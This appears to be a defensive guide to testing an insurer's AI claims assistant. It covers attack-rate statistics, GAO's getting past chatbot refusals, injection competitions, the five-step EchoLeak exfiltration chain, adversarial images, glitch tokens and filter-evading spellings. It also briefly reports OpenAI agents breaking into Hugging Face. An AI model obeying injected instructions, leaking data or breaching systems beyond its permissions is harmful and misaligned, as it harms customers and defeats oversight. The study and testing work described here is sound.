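The assessors can still see far more than a tester with queries only. The shortfall is mainly in who controls the access, because a company can steer auditors away from a problem without denying them access in general. An earlier pilot suggests that even limited internal access is useful. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, and that they found several new vulnerabilities in its internal monitoring system. No team limited to queries attempted the same task, so the pilot does not show how much the extra access contributed. The pilot and the newer assessments do give an idea of the staff time required. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week stay.

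All of these arrangements are voluntary, although some laws require audits in particular settings.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose that testers send the assistant 200 hostile letters and it pays out on six. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 3% in this test. Another 200 letters might produce three payments or ten, so the insurer needs a range as well. A common choice is the 95% Wilson interval. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a measured rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96, its limits are:

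(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.03 and n = 200, this gives about 1.4% to 6.4%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4%, but it is unreliable for rare events. After a test with no successes, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the assistant safe.

The interval is also a reason not to read much into small improvements. Suppose engineers change the system prompt and a second test of 200 letters produces two payments instead of six. If the change had no effect, the eight payments would still split at least this unevenly between the two tests about 28% of the time.

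An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that fifty attempts all fail is 0.97^50, or about 22%, so at least one succeeds about 78% of the time. The 3% is an estimate, and using the two ends of its Wilson interval gives a chance of at least one success in fifty anywhere from about 50% to 96%.

After 100 clean trials, five times as many as in the solicitor example, the failure rate could still be nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence, because an assistant that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 in 4.8% of cases (0.97^100). n clean trials put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, so the insurer needs about 3,000 clean trials to bring it below 0.1%. A person would need 250 hours to run them at five minutes each, which is the practical reason to automate them.

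The insurer should fix the number of trials before starting. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process* quotes a software adage that testing is complete "when either the time or funding runs out", and says this leaves organisations with a poor understanding of their risk. Stopping when the results look good is worse, because a team that reruns a 100-trial test after every minor change and reports the first clean run will eventually get one by luck.

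### Why attempts are not independent

The 78% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In practice the letters differ. Suppose the 200 trials were twenty letters sent ten times each, and one letter succeeded six times while the other nineteen never did. If those rates are accurate, a thief who picks a letter at random and sends it fifty times has only a 5% chance of being paid, far below the formula's 78%. If he spreads the fifty attempts across all twenty letters, his chance rises to about 89%. Once he has found the letter that works, he can expect six payments for every ten copies he sends.

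Real attackers tend to read a refusal, change the wording and share methods that work, so a calculation that assumes attempts are independent will usually understate the danger from a persistent attacker. The insurer can reduce that danger by limiting the number of attempts, for example by sending a customer's messages to a member of staff after three suspicious ones.

Repeating the same letters also makes the Wilson interval too narrow. With the results above, the standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 200 trials to the equivalent of just over 30 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 0.5% to 15%. Testers would therefore learn more from 200 different letters than from twenty letters sent ten times each. They still need some repeats, because a letter that succeeds once in ten attempts will usually fail on the first.

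### What GAO's 2026 tests established

In 2026, GAO ran its own tests instead of only describing developers' tests. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in which investigators posed as ordinary users and sought help with planning attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two platforms to a mass-casualty scenario and two to a scenario about damaging the electrical grid. All four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some stage. The investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each platform in under 12 hours.

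One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, and GAO had four, but its tests show much less about how often such attempts would succeed. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) notes that GAO ran one test on each model, although a single test could involve more than 300 prompts. Even if the four tests were comparable, their results would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 51%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms.

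IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the tests showed any advantage over ordinary internet searches. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any advantage in speed was outside its scope. The insurer needs a similar comparison for some of its own tests. If human claims handlers also pay out on 3% of forged letters, the assistant may still need fixing, but replacing it with people would not solve the problem.

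GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases by federal agencies, including how the agencies tested what they bought. According to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* (2026), agencies struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation, partly because AI systems vary so much. Under existing federal guidance, agencies should test a product before awarding the contract and use test data that the vendor cannot see. An insurer buying an assistant could adopt both practices at little cost.

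### How tests mislead

A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks that testers reuse. OpenAI, for example, replayed the requests behind 325 of the reviewed responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It told GAO that the model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives, which GAO did not independently verify. Even if the results are accurate, the investigators wrote those requests to get past an older model, and an attacker would write different ones for the newer model.

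An adaptive test avoids this problem because the attacker knows the defence and changes method in response. For the claims assistant, testers would receive the system prompt and any filter's rules, see the result of each attempt and have a fixed limit of perhaps fifty attempts per campaign. The insurer would then count the campaigns that ended in a payment rather than individual attempts, because attempts within a campaign depend on one another. An old attack set is still useful for checking that a later change hasn't reintroduced a known weakness.

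Automatic graders cause subtler errors. Testers who run thousands of trials usually have a program or another model mark the replies. Suppose a grader detects 70% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. In 1,000 trials with a true success rate of 3%, it would flag 21 of the 30 successful attacks and about 19 harmless replies. The reported rate of 4% is close to the true rate, but almost half of the flagged replies are harmless and nine successful attacks are missing. At a true rate of 0.1%, the same grader would report about 2.1%, about 20 times the true rate.

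If the insurer knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the total:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the first example, (0.0404 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) recovers the 3%. To estimate the error rates, a person has to mark a random sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, because checking only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed attack. For refunds, the insurer can avoid the issue by having ordinary code check the payment log.

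Grading is harder when the question is why an agent did something. Researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, quoted by Mother Jones, they conceded that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

Differences between the test environment and the real one can make the measured rate too high or too low. If testers start every trial with an empty memory, they will never see the March note redirect the May payment, and the measured rate will be too low. Removing a filter makes the model easier to study, but the measured rate will be too high for the whole deployment. *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that when the two companies tested each other's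 models in 2025, both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Testing the complete deployment is more realistic, but the results vary more. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. The insurer therefore needs more trials for the whole assistant than for the model alone.

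An overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate on one attack route. The insurer's six payments in 200 trials might all have come from 50 requests planted in the assistant's memory, with none from 150 crude requests sent straight to the inbox. The overall rate would still be 3%, but the rate for the memory route would be 12%, with a Wilson interval of about 6% to 24%. Adding 400 more crude requests that fail would reduce the overall rate to 1%. Naik recorded 1,269 failures under attack, or 4.8% of all evaluations, but that figure combines seven models and 22 categories of risk, so it may not describe any of the models well. The insurer should report a separate rate and interval for each of its six routes, because an attacker will concentrate on the weakest one.

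## Testing whether the model obeys instructions hidden in its data

The route from the inbox to the e-mail tool is the easiest of the six routes through the claims assistant for a stranger to try. He needs only the insurer's e-mail address, and if the attack works, the assistant sends him details of somebody's claim. To design a good test of this route, the testers need to know why the model might obey instructions in his e-mail.

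### One sequence of tokens

The system prompt, the customer's e-mail and attachments, the notes from earlier contacts and the policy passages all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. The insurer's software puts markers between these parts to show where each one begins and who supplied it.

The markers are tokens as well. Developers train models to give more weight to text that follows a system marker than to text in a document, and a well-trained model usually does so, but nothing in the architecture enforces this. A sentence in the garage's letter can make the most likely continuation a request to the e-mail tool. The model will then probably write that request, and the surrounding software will run it like any other.

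A database can keep commands and data apart. If a web page that looks up claims by surname pastes whatever the visitor types into the text of its database command, a visitor can type a "surname" that changes what the command does. This is SQL injection. In a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the surname separately, so the database treats the surname only as a search term, whatever characters it contains.

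Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that this comparison leads developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. It concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed, because a language model has no inherent boundary between instructions and data for a developer to enforce.

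David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises using ordinary code to restrict what the system can do, and considering not using a language model if the remaining risk is intolerable. The two accounts agree on the cause and differ mainly over what the comparison leads engineers to expect.

### A test for the claims assistant

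The testers set up a copy of the assistant with invented customers and a mailbox that captures outgoing messages instead of delivering them. They attack it through customer e-mails. An attacker controls an e-mail's body, its attachments and any letter forwarded in it, including text that a human reader would not see, so the test e-mails should cover hostile instructions in each of these places.

Next they define success so that ordinary code can check it. Here, success means that the e-mail tool sends any detail of a claim to an address the insurer has not recorded for that claim. With a vaguer definition, such as "the assistant behaved suspiciously", someone would have to judge every result.

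The test also needs two sets of benign e-mails as controls. The first repeats the hostile e-mails with the hidden instruction removed. If the assistant still sends details to a wrong address in some of these, the hidden instruction did not cause all of the attacks' apparent successes. The second contains genuine requests that resemble attacks, such as a customer asking the insurer to send a copy to the broker already named on her claim. Blocking these requests counts as a failure of the defence.

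The wording of the assistant's ordinary task affects how often an attack succeeds. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in simulated settings such as banking, travel and shopping, and sorted the tasks by how much the user left to the material the agent would read. Some requests gave the action and every detail, some gave the action but left a detail such as the payee to a document, and some told the agent to do whatever the document asked. With no defence in place, a fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases for the last group, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two. The claims assistant belongs in the last group because its standing instruction is to deal with whatever the customer has written. Testers who replaced this instruction with a precise command, such as "summarise this e-mail", would probably underestimate how often attacks succeed.

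Suppose six of 200 different hostile e-mails lead to a disclosure, which gives the same 3% rate and interval as the earlier example of forged letters. The testers should also report how well the assistant did its job, for example that it dealt correctly with 184 of 200 genuine e-mails. If a new filter reduced disclosures from six to two but correctly handled e-mails from 184 to 130, staff would have to answer 54 more e-mails by hand for every 200 genuine ones. The drop in disclosures could easily be chance, as before, but the drop in correctly handled e-mails could not, so the insurer would be more certain that the filter hinders the assistant's work than that it reduces disclosures.

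### Two public competitions

A few testers working for a few days will miss some attacks that a large number of attackers would think of. Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The security company Gray Swan hosted the competition, and the UK and US AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) made an agent violate its policies, and that every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

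The competition included direct attacks, in which participants spoke to the agent, and indirect attacks, in which they planted text in material the agent would read. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, such as unauthorised use of a tool, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These figures exceed 3.4% because a session could include several attempts. Participants chose their own targets and methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but an agent that reads strangers' letters all day is clearly exposed to the type of attack that succeeded more often.

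*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, limited to indirect injection, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, most of them from late 2025. They succeeded 8,648 times across 41 scenarios, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would rarely have that much information, so the researchers treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

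The rates leave out some attacks that matter to the insurer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply gave no sign of it in about 53% of those, which together give the published 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to the insurer, because once a claim has been sent to a stranger, the data is lost whether or not the reply mentions it. The testers could record concealment separately, since it affects how soon anyone notices the attack.

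Dziemian and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks in their sample that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Attacks that defeat a robust model are therefore the most useful for the insurer to collect. Open-weight models were generally less robust than the best closed ones. The correlation between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to injection was weak and not statistically significant, so the insurer could not have chosen a resistant base model from general capability scores.

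### Results for newer models

Developers have since reported much lower rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, which means attack success fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the same 3.77% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 0.05% for direct attacks.

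The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. It is a strong attacker; OpenAI reports that it beat GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of the second competition, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, and a model may resist a familiar attacker better than an unfamiliar one. Even a 0.21% success rate is not negligible if attacks are easy to repeat. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 330 attempts.

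In Anthropic's results, the success rate of attacks on the same model varies widely between tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. No attack on Opus 5 worked in 129 browser scenarios, though this is still compatible with a weakness in about 2% of such scenarios. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, a Gray Swan tool given a single attempt at Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time, a higher rate than attackers achieved with 15 attempts in the other test. Safeguards reduced that rate to 2.09%. In a browser, the rate for Opus 4.8 was about 31% before safeguards.

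VentureBeat reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a system through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th, at least one attempt had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. If attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78% after eight, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

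Fixed tests quickly become outdated, which is one reason Gray Swan repeats its competition with new scenarios. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026, with unintended payments among the harms tested. None of these results applies directly to the claims assistant, which uses a fine-tuned open-weight model. Fine-tuning on old claims e-mails might have weakened any resistance the base model had, so the insurer should test both the base model and the fine-tuned one.

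### Training the model to rank instructions

Developers can train a model to follow its system prompt over the user, and the user over anything in a document. They show it many conflicts between these sources and reward it for obeying the right one. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is the best evidence that such training can work. The insurer could not easily copy this training, because OpenAI used a specially built attacker and presumably a lot of computing power.

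SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, is a more realistic option. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested it on newly generated attacks, and 17.5% succeeded, the same share as with no defence. In a selection of older test cases, no attacks had succeeded against any configuration, including the undefended one. There were probably only about 40 new cases, since all the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%. The equal rates are a reason not to rely on SecAlign alone, though they do not prove that its training has no effect.

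A related defence that takes less effort is to mark outside text in the prompt and tell the model to treat it as data. David C considers this worthwhile because it makes attacks harder. In Ma and colleagues' tests, however, it was among the less effective defences.

### Detecting suspicious text

A filter checks incoming text before it reaches the model and removes or blocks anything that looks like an injected instruction. It is easy to add to an existing system and can look perfect against known attacks. Ma and colleagues tested several filters, first with the fixed attack from a standard benchmark and then with an adaptive attack. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the hidden text up to six times, with only the success rate of each version as feedback. Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases on GPT-4o-mini.

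PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Against ProtectAI, another classifier, 7.2% of fixed attacks and 15.4% of adaptive ones succeeded. When the user had left the choice of action to the document, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time. In those cases the attacker doesn't need to write anything that looks like an instruction, because the user has already told the agent to act on what the document says. The claims assistant has the same problem, because a letter asking the insurer to send the repair estimate to a new address looks much the same whether it is genuine or fraudulent.

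Both classifiers also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed by between a quarter and a half, because they deleted harmless text that the agents needed. The size of this reduction varies between filters. In *The Devil is in the Context*, the small classifier DeBERTa let 7.5% of attacks through, as did PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the text. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor but only 40% with DeBERTa, a difference that an insurer would miss if it compared only their security.

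Anthropic similarly reports that improved safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5, again in tests using its own attacker. But Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive tests have broken defences that had reported attack success rates of zero.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The third approach is to assume that the model will sometimes obey instructions hidden in its data, and to limit what those instructions can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs that do this. In one, the model makes a fixed plan before it reads any outside material. If an employee asks it to send today's schedule to her manager, it plans to read the calendar and then e-mail the manager. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change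 the recipient, but it can still change what the e-mail says.

Another design uses two models. A privileged model can call tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. For example, the quarantined model might find an address in a letter and store it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label in a plan without reading the address, and ordinary software fills in the address just before the tool call runs.

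CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and a separate interpreter runs it. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a policy, which might forbid sending claim details to an address taken from an e-mail. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with restricting which services an agent can reach. If the agent is allowed to send e-mail, an attacker can still use it to send out private data, whereas CaMeL can allow or block each message based on where its contents came from.

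CaMeL gives the strongest protection measured so far, but it also reduces the agent's usefulness the most. In *The Devil is in the Context*, it let through 2.5% of attacks, and the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor let through 7.5% of attacks. With perhaps 40 cases, that gap might be one successful attack against three, but the difference in usefulness is far too large to be chance. Ma and colleagues also found CaMeL the most effective defence overall and the most damaging to usefulness on four of their five models.

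CaMeL requires extra engineering. Its model has to write its program before seeing any tool's output, so someone must document the format of that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this necessary for reasonable performance and describes it as a modest task that engineers do once for each set of tools.

Other designs of this kind lost less usefulness. Progent limits the tools an agent may call to those the user's request needs, and ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a payee, only if it came from the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests, each lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points, and the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so its results in particular need independent confirmation. Another design, DRIFT, relies partly on a language model to judge whether an instruction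 conflicts with the user's task. DRIFT reduced usefulness by 18 points, and the adaptive attack raised its failure rate from 2.6% to 6.4%.

All of these designs start from a request the system can trust. The claims assistant doesn't have one, because customers write its requests and some of them may be thieves. For customer-service agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a stricter design, in which the model only chooses from a list of prepared actions. At the insurer, a quarantined model could read each e-mail and return a claim number and one label, such as "asks about progress". Ordinary code would then check that the sender matches the claim, look up the customer's address and send the answer there.

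With this arrangement, no wording could direct the message to a new address, because the model never supplies the address. An attacker could still get the model to choose the wrong label, or could first ask the insurer to change the recorded address, so address changes would need a separate identity check. The assistant would also handle unusual e-mails less well than before. The insurer could pass those e-mails to staff and use the same benign controls to measure how many there are.

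### EchoLeak

The best-documented injection flaw in a widely used product required several weaknesses at once. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their e-mails and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee one e-mail. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from public reports, without having reproduced it themselves. It depended on five links:

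1. When the employee asked Copilot a question, retrieval could put the outsider's e-mail in the context window beside confidential material.
2. A classifier that Microsoft had installed to catch injected instructions missed them, because the e-mail read like an ordinary request to its human recipient.
3. The model obeyed and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A filter removed links written in the usual format but overlooked an alternative one.
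4. The chat window loaded images automatically, so an address presented as an image sent the data without anyone clicking on it.
5. The browser refused images from unknown sites but trusted a Microsoft Teams service, which would fetch an outside address on request.

The attack needed the model to obey, but that alone was not enough. Without the fourth link in the chain, for example, the employee would have had to click. A tester who examined only the classifier might have reported a missed message as a minor fault. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the complete chain (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. It adds that Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked in this way.

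Microsoft completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and links in the alternative format from incoming outside content, which closes the gap in the third link in the chain. They also mention reports of an option that keeps outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations, which would address the first link. Their account is second-hand, and outsiders cannot inspect the change. If it is accurate, Microsoft blocked a route by which data could leave, but the model still tended to follow instructions in an e-mail.

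The software developer Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of a wider pattern he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and can send data out. The claims assistant meets all three conditions, and an attack on it takes far fewer steps than EchoLeak. The attack needs no image or trusted proxy because the insurer has given the assistant a tool that can send a message to any address.

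The testers should also check that they are looking for stolen data in the right place. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the data went out from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have shown no sign of it. If the insurer's e-mail tool ran on a supplier's machines, testers who monitored only the insurer's own network could likewise record a successful theft as a pass.

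## Testing for other weaknesses built into the model

A model can also fail on input that contains no hidden instruction. Slight changes to a photograph, an odd spelling or a very long file can alter its answer. The way it produces text can also reveal the subject of a reply, even over an encrypted connection. The insurer inherits most of these weaknesses from its base model, whatever tools it connects.

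### Small changes that flip a classifier

The insurer might add an image classifier to the claims assistant to sort photographs of damaged cars into repairable and written off. A customer who wants a larger payout could then alter a photograph too slightly for a claims handler to notice, but enough to change the classifier's answer. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases in which altered images made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

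Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to simple arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way. With d input values and weights w, the total shift is:

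ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = ε × d × mean absolute weight

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel. If the values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can store is 1/255. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, changing every value by one step shifts the score by 150,528 × 1/255 × 0.01, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the car is a write-off, this shift takes the classifier from 5% to 95% confidence.

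Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. If every weight had an absolute value of 0.01, the typical shift from noise would be about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller. A model can therefore classify thousands of grainy photographs correctly and still be easy to attack, so testers need to search for the worst change instead of adding noise.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers design deep networks to behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train. To test the idea, they calculated how each pixel affected a network's error, then changed every pixel by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increased the error. One network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The changes in that test were visible, but people could still read the digits.

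### Later explanations

The linear account explains how many tiny changes add up, but not why training produces weights that respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers learn certain patterns in images because they help predict the right label, even though the patterns are fragile and meaningless to people. In one experiment, they altered images until a model gave a chosen wrong label, then trained a new model on the altered images with those labels. The new model still classified unaltered images well, so the patterns must have carried real information about the labels.

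*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that this account leaves out attacks that exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. The difference probably matters for repair, because retraining might remove a blind spot, whereas a model retrained on the same photographs would learn the same fragile patterns. A tester can get some indication of which weakness is involved by trying the altered photograph on a separately trained classifier. If the photograph fools both classifiers, a shared pattern is the more likely cause.

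A newer explanation of adversarial examples is that networks accept too many images as examples of a class. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) measures how many independent directions images can vary in while a network remains at least 90% confident of the class. For one standard network, the number was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of a single class. The region that the network classifies as "cat" fills so much of the space of possible images that any photograph lies close to it. Across 18 networks, smaller regions correlated with better resistance to attacks, but the paper demonstrates a causal link only in a simplified mathematical model.

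Attacks can also transfer to models that the attacker cannot inspect. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, attacked three commercial models that describe images: GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered parts of an image in turn and noted how a model's description changed, which showed where it was easiest to mislead. They then used open models to calculate how to alter the image, and sent the altered image to the commercial model. The highest success rate was 97% when they had probed the target itself and 93% when they had probed only an open model. An assistant that described customers' photographs to a claims handler would face the same risk as a classifier.

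### What robust training costs

The main defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit test, it reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. In their original, smaller network, it also reduced the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

Adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy on harder tasks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with the published accuracy of normally trained ones. Against models of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of attack. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context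 Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, some loss can remain even with unlimited data. However, *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports a much smaller loss with a method for adapting models that combine images and text.

The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison classifies 78.8% of ordinary images correctly, but only 62.1% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, a change people barely notice. After a decade of work, the best model listed still gets more than a third of images wrong under attack. The newest models on the list date from 2024, so unlisted models may do better.

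The insurer can estimate whether robust training would be worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack. If a normally trained model failed on every attacked photograph, the robust model would make fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 15% of photographs were attacks. The insurer is unlikely to receive that many. But if an ordinary mistake costs £20 in staff time and a false write-off costs £2,000, the robust model is cheaper once about one photograph in 550 is an attack.

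Tests of a defended classifier need a strong attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that when researchers retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, they often found robustness more than ten points lower than earlier tests had reported. It also cites a benchmark of 16 models against nine kinds of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would achieve. The insurer should therefore run AutoAttack and then try changes that a customer could make with a camera or an editing program, such as a sticker on the bumper.

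A classifier that resists small changes to its input doesn't necessarily categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to create the images matched people's choices about half the time. This is weak evidence of a mismatch, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with the person on every image, which fixed the average at 50%. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to create the images, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

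Retraining therefore reduces this weakness but has a drawback. A wrapper (ordinary software around the model) could resize or compress each photograph, which disrupts some attacks, but an attacker who knows about that step can adapt to it. The most dependable measure is to limit the classifier to sorting photographs into queues and have a person approve every write-off.

### Rare tokens and odd spellings

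Text attacks can also exploit the step that cuts text into tokens. A typical tokeniser starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until it has a vocabulary of perhaps 128,000 tokens. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and never receives the letters themselves. Misspelling a common word may turn it from a single token into three or four unrelated ones.

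Developers often build the tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model. A string can therefore get its own token but rarely appear in the training data, which leaves the token's embedding close to its random starting value. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found that GPT-3 models asked to repeat this name evaded the request or produced an unrelated word.

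Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to search for such tokens when the weights are available, as they are for the claims assistant:

1. Convert each token to text and back again, and set aside any that ordinary text cannot produce.
2. Rank the rest by how untrained their embeddings look. Depending on the model, the sign is an unusually small embedding or one that resembles those of tokens known to be unused.
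3. Ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2%, and flag any token to which it gives a probability below 1% when it should be repeating it.

For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last step takes about 2,560 short prompts. Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely undertrained. Many of these tokens are fragments of computer code or of languages that the insurer's customers don't use, so the testers should check which ones occur in old e-mails. They should also run the search on the fine-tuned model.

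Differences in how a filter and the model read the same text are more useful to an attacker. If someone inserts an invisible character into the word "refund", a filter that searches for the word will miss it, but the model may still interpret the sentence correctly. Some invisible characters can also carry text that the model reads but a human reviewer doesn't see. HiddenLayer, a security company, described a related attack in *TokenBreak* (2025). Adding a letter to certain words changed how a filter's tokeniser split them, so the filter passed the message, but the target model still interpreted it correctly. Filters with two common types of tokeniser were vulnerable, but those with a third type, Unigram, were not.

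To test for this, the insurer could take 200 old e-mails and make several versions of each, with typing errors, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible characters. The assistant should choose the same action for every version. Testers also need to run each unaltered e-mail several times, because the assistant can respond differently to identical input. If its action changes in 2% of these repeats and 9% of the altered versions, the alterations probably account for about seven of the nine percentage points.

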